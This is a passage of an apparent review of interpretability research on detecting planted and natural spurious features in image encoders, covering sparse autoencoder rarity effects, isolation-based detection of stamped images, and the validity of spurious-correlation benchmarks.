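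These numbers are only illustrative. Real features are not perpendicular, and training doesn't necessarily find the best dictionary. It may leave some latents unused. The artifact then doesn't have to displace another feature, but it may still be too rare for training to find. The penalty term also doesn't apply to TopK SAEs, where the artifact must instead be among the $K$ strongest features of an image.

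The stamp is rarer in the training data if the SAE is trained on patch vectors. If the encoder divides each image into 49 patches and the stamp covers one, a stamp on one image in 2,000 appears in one patch vector in 98,000. A competing feature that also fills a single patch becomes rarer by the same factor, but a texture such as grass or sky may fill most of an image and become only slightly rarer. The stamp's rarity may be offset if it changes its own patch vector more than it changes the embedding of the whole image, or if the encoder spreads information about it to other patches. Patch vectors may make it easier to separate the stamp from its class, as the chest-drain experiment suggested, but may also make the stamp too rare for the SAE to learn a latent for it.

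These frequencies all refer to the images used to train the SAE. If experimenters train the encoder on stamped images but the SAE on unstamped ones, $p$ is zero and a latent for the stamp does not reduce the SAE's training loss, however much the encoder relies on the stamp. The SAE could still have a latent that responds to the stamp, but only if the stamp resembles something in the unstamped images.

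### What trained sparse autoencoders do with rare concepts

Most of the evidence on rare concepts comes from language models. *Decoding Dark Matter* (Muhamed, Diab and Smith, 2024) describes earlier work in which researchers found that a very large SAE had latents for some of San Francisco's neighbourhoods but none for smaller places such as individual coffee shops. They suggested that a concept appearing once in a billion tokens (words or parts of words) might need an SAE with a billion latents. If the same rule of thumb held for images, an SAE with a few thousand latents could represent a stamp that appears on one image in 2,000. This is more optimistic than the example above, but the rule does not account for how strong the artifact and its competitors are.

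Experiments with known features support the idea that common features crowd out rare ones. In *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs*, Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) trained TopK SAEs with only 80 latents on data generated from ten groups of 80 features, some much more common than others. The number of latents that matched a group was roughly proportional to the group's frequency raised to the power 1.4, so a group ten times as common as another would get about 25 times as many latents. By this rule, the most common group gets about 38 of the 80 latents and the rarest gets one or two. This agrees with what Korznikov and colleagues found with larger synthetic dictionaries.

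A rare feature may also get a latent in one training run but not in the next. Song and colleagues trained several SAEs, each with 16,384 latents, on a small language model, changing only the random starting values. They paired latents from different runs and measured the cosine similarity between the directions in each pair.

| Activations per million tokens | Latents | Average similarity between runs |
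|---|---|---|
| 0.1–2.4 | 127 | 0.51 |
| 2.4–54 | 2,542 | 0.74 |
| 54–1,200 | 10,013 | 0.84 |
| 1,200–26,700 | 3,548 | 0.89 |
| 26,700–592,200 | 33 | 0.96 |

A stamp on one image in 2,000 appears 500 times per million images, which would put it in the middle row. If it is on one patch in 98,000, it appears about ten times per million patches, which would put it in the second row. Text and images may differ, and the table describes only concepts that got a latent, so it probably understates the problem for rare concepts. Still, if one SAE misses a rare artifact, experimenters should train several more before concluding that the method can't find it.

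Differences between runs also affect naming. Song and colleagues had a language model describe the paired latents and rate how similar each pair's two descriptions were, from 1 to 10. Pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.58 had an average rating of 8.3, while those below 0.11 averaged 1.7.

There is much less evidence for image encoders. Klotz and colleagues looked for latents that matched "purple underparts" in an SAE trained on bird photographs. None of the four images that most activated the matched latents showed a bird with purple underparts. They attribute this to how few photographs have the feature. That is plausible, but they show it for only one concept and don't plot matching scores against frequency.

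None of the studies discussed so far gives a curve of SAE recovery against injection rate in an image encoder. Producing one would require planting the same artifact at many rates, confirming at each rate that the encoder relies on it, and training several SAEs per encoder. Experimenters would also need to vary the artifact's frequency in the SAE's training images while keeping the encoder fixed. Otherwise they couldn't tell whether a rare artifact was missed because the encoder represented it weakly or because the SAE was trained on too few examples of it.

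#### Making the artifact less rare for the SAE

Researchers who suspect that an SAE is missing rare concepts can change its training data. Muhamed and colleagues started with a small sample of physics texts, retrieved similar passages from a large collection of web text, and continued training an existing SAE on them. The resulting SAE had latents related to more of the rare physics words than one trained further on the general collection.

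They also tested this on a spurious feature. A classifier had learned to distinguish professors from nurses using biographies in which every professor was a man and every nurse a woman. Removing gender-related latents raised worst-group accuracy to 76.0% with a general SAE and to 88.5% with an SAE further trained on passages the researchers had retrieved from a general text collection, using five of the biographies as examples. The advantage nearly disappeared when they also retrained the classifier (89.0% against 89.5%). They chose the latents using data in which gender and profession were unrelated, so they had to know that gender was the spurious feature.

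For images, someone could get a similar effect without knowing the artifact by training a separate SAE on each class. If half the images in one of 1,000 classes have a stamp, it appears in 50% of the training images for that class's SAE, instead of 0.05% of the full dataset. This might also keep the stamp and the class from sharing a latent. If every image shows a bird, the SAE can represent the bird in the constant vector $b$ that it adds to every reconstruction, and the stamp can have its own latent. But ImageNet has only about 1,200 images per class, so each dictionary would have to be small, and someone would need to examine up to 1,000 of them.

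Muhamed and colleagues also changed the training loss to give more weight to examples that the SAE reconstructs badly:

$$\tilde{L} = \frac{1}{t}\log\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} e^{t L_i}\right)$$

Here $L_i$ is the ordinary loss on example $i$ of a batch of $N$. As $t$ approaches zero, this becomes the average loss, and when $t$ is very large, it is close to the largest loss in the batch. In a small language model, a large $t$ reduced the errors on rare tokens and slightly raised the average error. With images, this loss could help find a rare stamp that strongly changes the embedding, but it would give the same extra weight to corrupted files and other unusual images.

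### Finding stamped images because they are rare

Some searches benefit from an artifact's rarity. Huang and colleagues looked for stamped images by checking how isolated their embeddings were. They compared each image with a random batch of 2,048 image-caption pairs and measured $d_k$, the distance to its $k$-th nearest neighbour, usually with $k = 16$. Another of their scores compares this distance with the same distance for each neighbour:

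$$\text{SLOF}(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{o \in N_k(x)} \frac{d_k(x)}{d_k(o)}$$

where $N_k(x)$ contains the $k$ nearest neighbours of $x$. A score well above 1 means that $x$ is in a sparser region than its neighbours. Neither score uses class labels or any information about the trigger.

The researchers tested both scores on the patch with replaced captions at several frequencies. The table shows AUROC values for the ResNet-50 encoder.

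| Overall frequency | $k$ | Distance to $k$-th neighbour | SLOF |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 16 | 99.8% | 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 16 | 100% | 100% |
| 1% | 16 | 100% | 100% |
| 5% | 16 | 100% | 99.9% |
| 10% | 16 | 95.4% | 63.0% |
| 10% | 256 | 100% | 100% |

Huang and colleagues explain that when stamped images are rare, each has few or no others in its batch, so its nearest neighbours are distant clean images. At 10%, a batch contains about 205 stamped images, which can be one another's neighbours. Raising $k$ to 256 makes the comparison include clean images again. Rarity can't fully explain the results, because at 5% a batch has about 100 stamped images, more than enough to supply 16 neighbours, and detection is still nearly perfect.

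An AUROC of 99.9% at a frequency of 0.01% is also less useful than it sounds, because a SLOF threshold that catches 95% of the stamped images flags 0.25% of the clean ones. In a collection of 2.3 million images, that threshold would flag about 220 stamped images and 5,750 clean ones, so a person checking the flagged images would find the patch on roughly one in 27.

The patch with original captions was much harder to detect. SLOF had an AUROC of 97.1% for ResNet-50, but catching 95% of the stamped images meant flagging 11% of the clean ones. At that threshold, about one flagged image in 170 would have the patch. For ViT-B/16, which had mostly not learned to rely on the patch, the AUROC was 71.5%.

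Huang and colleagues also ranked images from the original collection, which had no planted triggers, and inspected the most isolated ones. They found placeholders for images that were no longer available, and a group of similar birthday-cake pictures with identical captions. The cake pictures appeared 798 times, making up about 0.03% of the data. They then optimised a pattern to match the cake caption. Adding it to other photographs made their CLIP model choose that caption 92% of the time.

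They call this an unintentional backdoor, but the evidence is weaker than for the planted patch. The optimisation started from a picture of a birthday cake, and matching a picture of a cake to a caption about a cake isn't a mistake in itself. The comparison patterns, optimised for "great white shark", started from random pixels and succeeded 45% and 13% of the time. The experiment does show that a search for isolated embeddings can draw attention to a repeated image at a frequency of 0.03%.

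### Stronger correlations and fewer exceptions

Whether methods that group a classifier's errors find an artifact depends less on how often it appears overall than on how strongly it correlates with the label. The main tests that vary this correlation are from 2022 and 2023, so they cover older methods.

In *Domino*, Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022) built 1,235 test cases from photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. In some, they selected the data so that an attribute had a correlation of 0.2 to 0.8 with the label. In others, one subgroup made up only 1% to 10% of its class, or had many wrong labels. They kept a trained classifier only if its accuracy was at least 10 percentage points lower on the affected group than elsewhere. A search therefore can't fail merely because the classifier never learned the correlation, which separates how often an artifact must appear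 to be learned from how often it must appear to be found.

Domino embeds the images with CLIP or a similar model, then looks for groups whose members have similar embeddings, the same true class and the same predicted class. To name a group, it subtracts the class's average embedding from the group's and picks the phrase closest to the result from a list. Domino found the intended group in 36% of the cases, compared with at most 23% for earlier methods. In photographs with a planted correlation, its top phrase was the right name or a synonym 41% of the time.

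For these correlations, however, a much simpler method that only sorted the images by their true and predicted classes found the groups in photographs more accurately. This makes sense if a classifier relies heavily on the background, since it will mostly misclassify images with a misleading background. Eyuboglu and colleagues leave improving performance on weak correlations to future work.

A stronger correlation makes each exception more likely to cause a mistake, but it also leaves fewer exceptions. In *FACTS*, Yenamandra, Ramesh and colleagues (2023) show both effects with NICO++, a collection of photographs of objects in different surroundings. They paired each of six classes with one of six contexts, such as grass or water, and made three versions of the data, in which an average of 75%, 90% or 95% of the images with a given context showed the matching class. The gap in accuracy between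 images that followed the pattern and images that broke it grew as the percentage rose.

The exceptions fall into 30 groups, one for each mismatched class and context. The training set sizes imply an average of about 78 images per group in the 75% version and about 13 in the 95% version. A search with similarly few exceptions may not identify what they have in common, even if the classifier gets all of them wrong.

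Yenamandra and colleagues report that Domino did not generalise well to severe correlations. Their method, FACTS, first trains a classifier with a strong penalty on large weights, which pushes it to rely on whatever is easiest to learn, often the context. They try several penalties and keep the one for which the classifier's confidence in the correct label varies most within each class. FACTS then groups the images of each class by their CLIP embeddings and the classifier's predictions. In tests, it improved on earlier methods by up to 35 percentage points in precision among the top ten images of a group.

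FACTS in effect deliberately lowers the first threshold by training a classifier to rely on the correlation more than an ordinary one would. This makes the exceptions easier to separate, but the original model may hardly use the correlation that the resulting groups reveal in the data. Reporting that correlation as a spurious feature of the original model could then be a false alarm.

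## How planted artifacts differ from natural ones

People mostly use search methods to find spurious features already in their data, not ones that experimenters planted. A typical planted square is visible, looks the same every time, stays in one part of the image, doesn't cover the object and has nothing to do with the task. Natural spurious features can differ in all of these ways, which affects how well a planted test can predict whether a method will find them.

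### A timestamp and a band-aid

Photographs of skin lesions already contain artifacts, so planted artifacts can be compared directly with natural ones. Band-aids appear mostly next to benign lesions, while rulers and ink marks appear mostly next to malignant ones. Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, trained some networks on the original photographs and others on a version with a timestamp on 1% of the melanoma images. They then added the timestamp or a band-aid to every test image. A program had cut the band-aids out of other photographs.

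| Network | Artifact | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, artifact on every image |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Planted timestamp | 84% | 54% |
| ResNet-18 | Real band-aid | 84% | 79% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | Planted timestamp | 87% | 55% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | Real band-aid | 87% | 82% |

The timestamp lowered accuracy by about 30 points and the band-aid by only 5, but the difference in reliance is smaller than these numbers suggest. The timestamp points to melanoma, which is wrong for most of the collection, while the band-aid points to a benign lesion, which is often right. A network could therefore rely heavily on the band-aid without losing much accuracy. The researchers also acknowledge that the cutting and pasting was error-prone.

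Heatmaps give a different impression. In ResNet-18, the timestamp received 30% of the relevance for the prediction, and the band-aid received 26%. The band-aid's share may be high partly because it covers more of the picture. The researchers had labels for both artifacts, so the experiment compares how much the networks rely on them, not how easily a search without labels would find them.

### Traces that no viewer would notice

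Most planted artifacts are visible, so a search's output is easy to check. In *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025) studied properties that people rarely notice, such as JPEG compression, sharpening and camera make. They tested 47 encoders without retraining them. For compression, they saved ImageNet photographs at random quality levels and trained a linear classifier to identify the level from the embedding. With the best encoders trained on images and text, the group that includes CLIP, the classifier was right more than 80% of the time, compared with 17% for guessing among the six levels.

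Camera makes are harder to test because the subject of a photograph can indicate which make of camera took it. To remove most of this information, the researchers covered the central 95% of each image. Every encoder in CLIP's group still identified the manufacturer more than 20% of the time, and some did so more than 30% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing.

These classifiers show that the embeddings contain the traces. To test whether the traces affect predictions, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Invisible Shortcuts*, classified images by their nearest neighbours in embedding space. In one condition, the test image had the same compression as the images of its own class and different compression from all the others. In the other condition, this was reversed. The distraction score is the difference in accuracy:

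$$\Delta = \lvert A_{\text{own class matches}} - A_{\text{other classes match}} \rvert$$

An encoder that ignores compression would score zero.

Stojnić and colleagues also planted a correlation between compression and class. They assigned each ImageNet class one of 22 JPEG settings, gave each image its class's setting with probability $p$ and a random setting otherwise, and trained networks from scratch. As $p$ increased, the networks identified compression more accurately, and compression interfered more with their predictions. A strong correlation lowered accuracy on ordinary test images but raised it on test images with the same planted correlation.

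This experiment compares planted and natural correlations using Cramér's V, a measure of association that runs from 0 to 1. V is roughly equal to $p$ in the planted data and is 0.047 in the original ImageNet, so the natural correlation is about as strong as planting at 5%. Planted correlations are often much stronger. In two of the datasets in *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026), for example, the spurious attribute agrees with the label in 98% of training images.

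The weak natural correlation may still have an effect, since a network trained on the original ImageNet identified compression better than one trained with $p = 0$. But training on images saved at random quality levels may itself make a network ignore compression, so the correlation might not explain the whole difference.

The topics of web image captions are similarly correlated with camera settings. Among about 40 million images from a version of LAION-2B, photographs with captions about football tended to have longer focal lengths than photographs of plots of land. Stojnić and colleagues used CLIP's loss to train encoders on three selections of 6.4 million images. The association between caption topics and camera settings was left at its natural strength in one selection, weakened in another and strengthened in the third. The stronger association consistently made encoders more prone to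 interference from the type of camera.

A latent for compression would be as hard to name as one for the message hidden in the lowest bits of skin-lesion photographs. Few planting experiments use artifacts like these, and most of the methods that Adebayo and colleagues tested failed to detect even the visible blur they had planted.

### Dependencies that come from the training method

Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to the body language of the people around it. Kauffmann and colleagues use the name for models that give right answers for wrong reasons. Their method, BiLRP, needs no class labels because it explains why an encoder treats two images as similar. It divides the dot product of the two embeddings among pairs of image regions:

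$$\text{BiLRP}(x, x') = \sum_k R\big(\Phi_k(x)\big) \otimes R\big(\Phi_k(x')\big)$$

Here $\Phi_k(x)$ is the $k$-th entry of image $x$'s embedding, $R$ divides that entry among the image's regions, and $\otimes$ multiplies each region's share in one image by each region's share in the other. A large value for two regions that both contain text means the text makes the images similar.

The researchers then measured performance on data where the irrelevant feature no longer helped. They also studied two systems that look for defects in photographs of manufactured products. The scores are accuracies, except in the last two rows, which give F1 scores.

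| Model | Task | Irrelevant feature | Original data | Changed data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubMedCLIP | COVID-19 in X-rays | Printed annotations | 88.6% | 75.2% |
| CLIP | Kinds of truck | Logo | 85.0% | 80.5% |
| CLIP | Kinds of fish | People, especially faces | 86.5% | 83.8% |
| SimCLR | Kinds of fish | People | 82.2% | 78.6% |
| Barlow Twins | Kinds of fish | People | 83.1% | 75.6% |
| D2Neighbors | Product defects | Fine detail | 0.92 | 0.80 |
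| PatchCore | Product defects | Fine detail | 0.92 | 0.85 |

Some of these effects are clearer than others. A network trained on labels in the ordinary way lost 2.0 points on the fish, so CLIP's loss of 2.7 is hardly unusual. PubMedCLIP, a version of CLIP for medical images, did worse on X-rays from one of the two sources, wrongly reporting COVID-19 in 10 of the 25 images without it (40%). But the sample is small, and X-rays from this source may be harder for other reasons too.

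D2Neighbors compares each photograph pixel by pixel with photographs of products without defects, and irrelevant fine detail had been adding to its scores. Switching to a better resizing program, which smooths fine detail, raised the share of defects D2Neighbors missed from 4% to 26%. Blurring the images first almost eliminated the drop in F1.

Kauffmann and colleagues attribute these dependencies more to the training methods than to the data. SimCLR and Barlow Twins, for example, train an encoder to give similar embeddings to two altered crops of the same photograph. If an angler is in the middle of the photograph, the encoder can match the crops using the angler alone, and representing the fish does little to improve the match. Planting an artifact changes only the data, so it doesn't reproduce causes that lie in the training method.

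A planted artifact also doesn't reproduce the fault that results from a natural one. A general encoder should represent people, so a latent for people is not a mistake. The encoder is unreliable for classifying fish because it represents the fish too weakly, and a search that lists its existing latents could easily miss this.

### Varied appearance and overlap with the object

Planted shapes tend to be neatly placed. In *Machine Learning from Explanations* (2025), images of foxes have a square in the top left corner and images of cats have one in the top right. Other datasets in the study have squares in varying positions, but never over the parts of the image that justify the label.

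Graffiti on freight cars is a natural spurious feature that can have any colour or shape and is painted on the object the classifier should recognise. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) traces the connected features that contribute most to a network's prediction. In seven ImageNet classes with previously reported spurious features, including freight cars, the top three groups of connected features consistently contained the important ones. These results can be checked only partly, because the earlier reports do not list every spurious feature in the classes.

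A colour can overlap with the object even more completely. *From What to How* (Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues, 2025) trained a linear classifier for melanoma on the embeddings of a CLIP model for skin lesions. Two of the most influential SAE latents responded to red or pink backgrounds. Adding red to the test images lowered accuracy on melanomas from 80.5% to 59.9% but raised it on other lesions from 68.1% to 82.8%. These opposite changes show that red pushed the classifier towards "not melanoma" and didn't just damage the images.

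The researchers then trained a classifier that relied less on this colour, and adding red lowered its accuracy on melanomas by only about 5 points. One of the two latents now counted as evidence for melanoma, and that use can be medically valid if the lesion itself is red. The same latent can therefore be spurious or useful depending on where the colour is. A square that never touches the lesion can't test whether a search makes this distinction.

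### Several features and no agreed list

A single skin-lesion photograph can contain a ruler, ink marks and hair, but most experiments plant only one artifact. Alavi's experiment with eight artifacts showed that when a test removes one, the others can keep the prediction unchanged. Natural features may also be related to each other. When Stojnić and colleagues strengthened only the correlation between compression and class, their networks also became better at identifying resizing, camera make and aperture. A search that reported "camera type" in this experiment would be marked wrong because the planted answer was compression, but it might have found a real effect.

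People may also disagree about whether a feature is spurious. Pahde and colleagues note in their later study that ink marks on skin have a medical meaning because dermatologists draw them, but the marks don't cause the disease. They might help predict disease at a hospital that always marks suspicious lesions, but they would be absent from a photo a patient takes of a mole at home.

*"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) describes an automatic search that doesn't need people to judge each feature. It defines a spurious feature as one that the model relies on but that rarely occurs with the class in an unbiased environment. Its examples are how an ImageNet classifier treats freight cars and hummingbirds. Under this definition, people can still disagree about which environments are unbiased. Whether graffiti counts as a spurious feature of freight cars, for example, would depend on whether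 the photographs came from a railway yard with a lot of graffiti or showed new cars.

Confirming natural features can take a lot of work. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) collects spurious correlations that mislead vision-language models. People and a model first checked the candidates, and the researchers then generated 20 synthetic images for each of the 194 that remained. This cost only about $310, but it tested candidates that someone had already proposed.

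### Hundreds of unexpected components in CLIP

The search by Dreyer and colleagues shows how many unexpected features a natural model can have. They trained an SAE with 30,000 latents on CLIP's embeddings of ImageNet photographs. If $y$ is the similarity between an image and a class name, and $a_j$ is the activation of latent $j$, they estimated the latent's contribution as

$$R_j \approx a_j \frac{\partial y}{\partial a_j}$$

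which approximates how much the similarity would fall if the latent were zero. For each class, they measured the usual contribution of every latent on images of that class. They then looked at images that didn't belong to the class but still matched its name well, and flagged latents whose contribution was far above the usual level, typically by more than three standard deviations.

Manual inspection of the flagged latents revealed more than 220 failure cases of four kinds: words with two meanings, compound nouns, printed text and spurious visual correlations. For example, CLIP matches "crane" to both the bird and the machine, and "Egyptian cat" can match Egyptian things that are not cats. These two errors arise from the class name, so a stamp on an image cannot reproduce them.

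The study also compared latents with a list of about 21,000 class names and looked for active latents that matched none of the names well. These included latents for clip art, images from video games and maps of US states. An unexpected latent isn't necessarily a spurious feature, since it is useful for CLIP to recognise clip art.

Most of the latents were hard to interpret. Latents that activated more strongly tended to have more similar top images (correlation 0.75). If planted stamps produce unusually strong activations, tests that use them may overestimate how easily people can name weaker natural features.

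### Scoring SPELUNKA without an answer key

Parent, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *SPELUNKA*, searched for unexpected associations in image retrieval. A user supplies images of one kind, such as televisions, and a query, such as "expensive". One model captions the images, and another extracts objects and descriptions from the captions. For each item $e$, the method calculates

$$\Delta(e) = p_{\text{top}}(e) - p_{\text{all}}(e)$$

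where $p_{\text{top}}$ is the item's frequency among the images that the encoder ranks highest for the query, and $p_{\text{all}}$ is its frequency in the whole set.

An imperfect captioner can still show whether an item is more common in the top images than in the rest. Suppose it mentions the item in a share $\alpha$ of the images that contain it and a share $\beta$ of those that don't, and that these rates are the same in both groups. The expected measured difference is then $(\alpha - \beta)$ times the true difference, so it has the right sign if $\alpha > \beta$. For a property that captions never mention, such as JPEG compression, both rates are zero and so is the measured difference.

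Nobody has a full list of the true associations, so Parent and colleagues used several substitutes. For the first, they took the 16 items with the largest differences, measured how similar each image was to each item, and trained a classifier on these similarities to predict which images would be in the top 5% for the query. The average AUROC over six sets of images was 0.93, compared with 0.72 to 0.86 for a clustering method adapted from Domino. But an encoder's similarities are likely to predict its own rankings, and the study doesn't report how well 16 random phrases would do.

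The second was replication. The researchers searched one collection of faces with the query "person" and checked the results on another. Of 15 associations found in both collections, 14 had the same direction. This is good evidence that the associations come from the encoders rather than from chance patterns in one dataset. It doesn't show that they are harmful or irrelevant, and the researchers leave that judgement to people.

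Waterbirds was one of the test cases with known answers. The extracted items included water, ocean, trees and forest. This shows that the captions mention backgrounds, but not that the search connected those backgrounds to the type of bird.

In the most informative check, the researchers planted grey images by removing the colour from half of a set of television photographs, then searched the set for "expensive" with CLIP. None of the top 20 photographs was grey, which would happen about one time in a million if colour made no difference. SPELUNKA ranked "black-and-white" as the most biased item. After the researchers removed the black-and-white direction from the query, grey photographs appeared about as often as in the whole set. They had not retrained CLIP, so its association between colour and "expensive" was natural, and the planted images only made it visible. This is a useful compromise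 between planted and natural artifacts, but the researchers report only one such test.

### Whether planted tests are too easy or too strange

Planted tests may be too easy because a planted stamp usually has a fixed form and correlates strongly with one class, and experimenters often adjust it until the model clearly relies on it. A search could find every such stamp and still miss natural artifacts such as graffiti, a red tint or the effects of a camera.

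One reply is that failure on an easy test is still informative. If natural features are harder to find at every stage, the share of planted artifacts that a method recovers is an upper limit on the share of natural ones it would recover. A method that misses a large stamp that the model relies on heavily would then have little chance of finding a faint tint. A method that succeeds on planted artifacts would still need a harder test.

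Experimenters can also make the test harder. The compression experiment used an artifact that people barely notice and varied the correlation continuously. The triggers in the trojan experiments included natural objects such as forks and chairs, which vary in appearance. Researchers can also create the correlation without editing any images, by choosing which ones to include, as Fel and colleagues did with chest drains. This keeps the feature realistic, but experimenters need labels for it, and selecting images may introduce other, unknown correlations.

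Conversely, a planted stamp may be harder to find than a natural feature. CLIP's training data includes millions of images containing text, people and water, and an SAE trained on ordinary photographs may already have latents for these but none for an arbitrary grey patch. A description model may also recognise a ruler more readily than a pattern with no common name. If so, a search could miss the stamp because it is unusual, and the failure would be weak evidence about whether the search can find rulers.

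Rarity adds to this problem. In the skin-lesion experiment, a timestamp on only 1% of the melanoma images strongly affected the networks, perhaps because nothing else in the photographs looked like it. An SAE might still have had no latent for such a rare timestamp.

The later study by Pahde and colleagues supports both worries. Grouping images by heatmap revealed the planted black circle but not the natural rulers, and grouping neurons did the reverse. How well a method finds planted artifacts is therefore not a strict upper limit on how well it finds natural ones.

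The best layer to search also depended on the artifact. Later layers had a usable direction for pacemakers in chest X-rays, but early layers didn't. Middle layers worked best for locating the planted timestamp, and earlier layers for the planted circle. A search tuned to find a simple planted shape might therefore use the wrong layer for a natural object.

An experiment could separate strangeness from the other differences by planting two artifacts of similar size and contrast at the same rate, one cut from real photographs and one abstract. The cut-out band-aids show that planting real objects is feasible, although the copying would need to be cleaner. If a search found the real object more often, familiarity would be a likely explanation.

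### Whether rankings of methods carry over

Even if planted tests give the wrong recovery rates, they could still show which method is best. The closest evidence comes from *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun, 2024), which examines benchmarks for mitigation, or reducing a model's reliance on an already known spurious feature. Its results therefore don't directly test discovery.

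In published results for 22 methods, scores on Waterbirds, which has pasted backgrounds, were negatively correlated with scores on NICO++, which has real surroundings. The best method on Waterbirds was the second worst on NICO++. Scores on Waterbirds and CelebA, which contains natural portraits, agreed only mildly.

Bell and colleagues propose three requirements for a useful benchmark. An ordinary model should do much worse on some groups than on others, different methods should get different scores, and similar benchmarks should rank methods similarly. ImageNetBG, a benchmark based on image backgrounds, failed all three.

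To decide which benchmarks are similar, they measure how much of the difficulty comes from the spurious correlation:

$$K = \log \frac{P(Y \mid X, M_{\text{reweighted}})}{P(Y \mid X, M_{\text{ordinary}})}$$

Here $X$ and $Y$ are the images and labels of the group on which the model does worst. The ordinary model can use the correlation freely, while the reweighted model gives more weight to images from small groups, which discourages it from using the correlation. A high $K$ means that this reweighting helps a lot.

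Judging by $K$, the disagreement isn't simply between planted and natural data. Waterbirds has a $K$ of 1.32, and CheXpert, a collection of real chest X-rays, has 1.35. CelebA has 2.39. NICO++ has −0.47, so spurious correlations don't seem to be its main difficulty. Among the more valid benchmarks, those with similar values of $K$ tended to agree more, though not always on the winner. Citybirds, a copy of Waterbirds with urban and rural backgrounds, has the same $K$ as Waterbirds, but a different method came first.

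The timestamp and the band-aid show why the second requirement matters. Pahde and colleagues used them to compare five ways of correcting a network. For ResNet-18, accuracy after correction ranged from 54% to 73% with the timestamp, which was planted, but was 79% for all five methods with the band-aid, which occurs naturally. Because the methods scored the same on the natural artifact, that test couldn't confirm or contradict the ranking from the planted one.

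Bell and colleagues advise choosing a method by its results on the benchmark most similar to one's own problem. This advice is hard to follow for discovery, because calculating $K$ requires knowing which images have the spurious feature, and someone searching for an unknown feature doesn't know this. They would have to either judge similarity by other means, such as the type of image and encoder, or test whether the same method does well on several planted artifacts that differ in visibility, variety and position.
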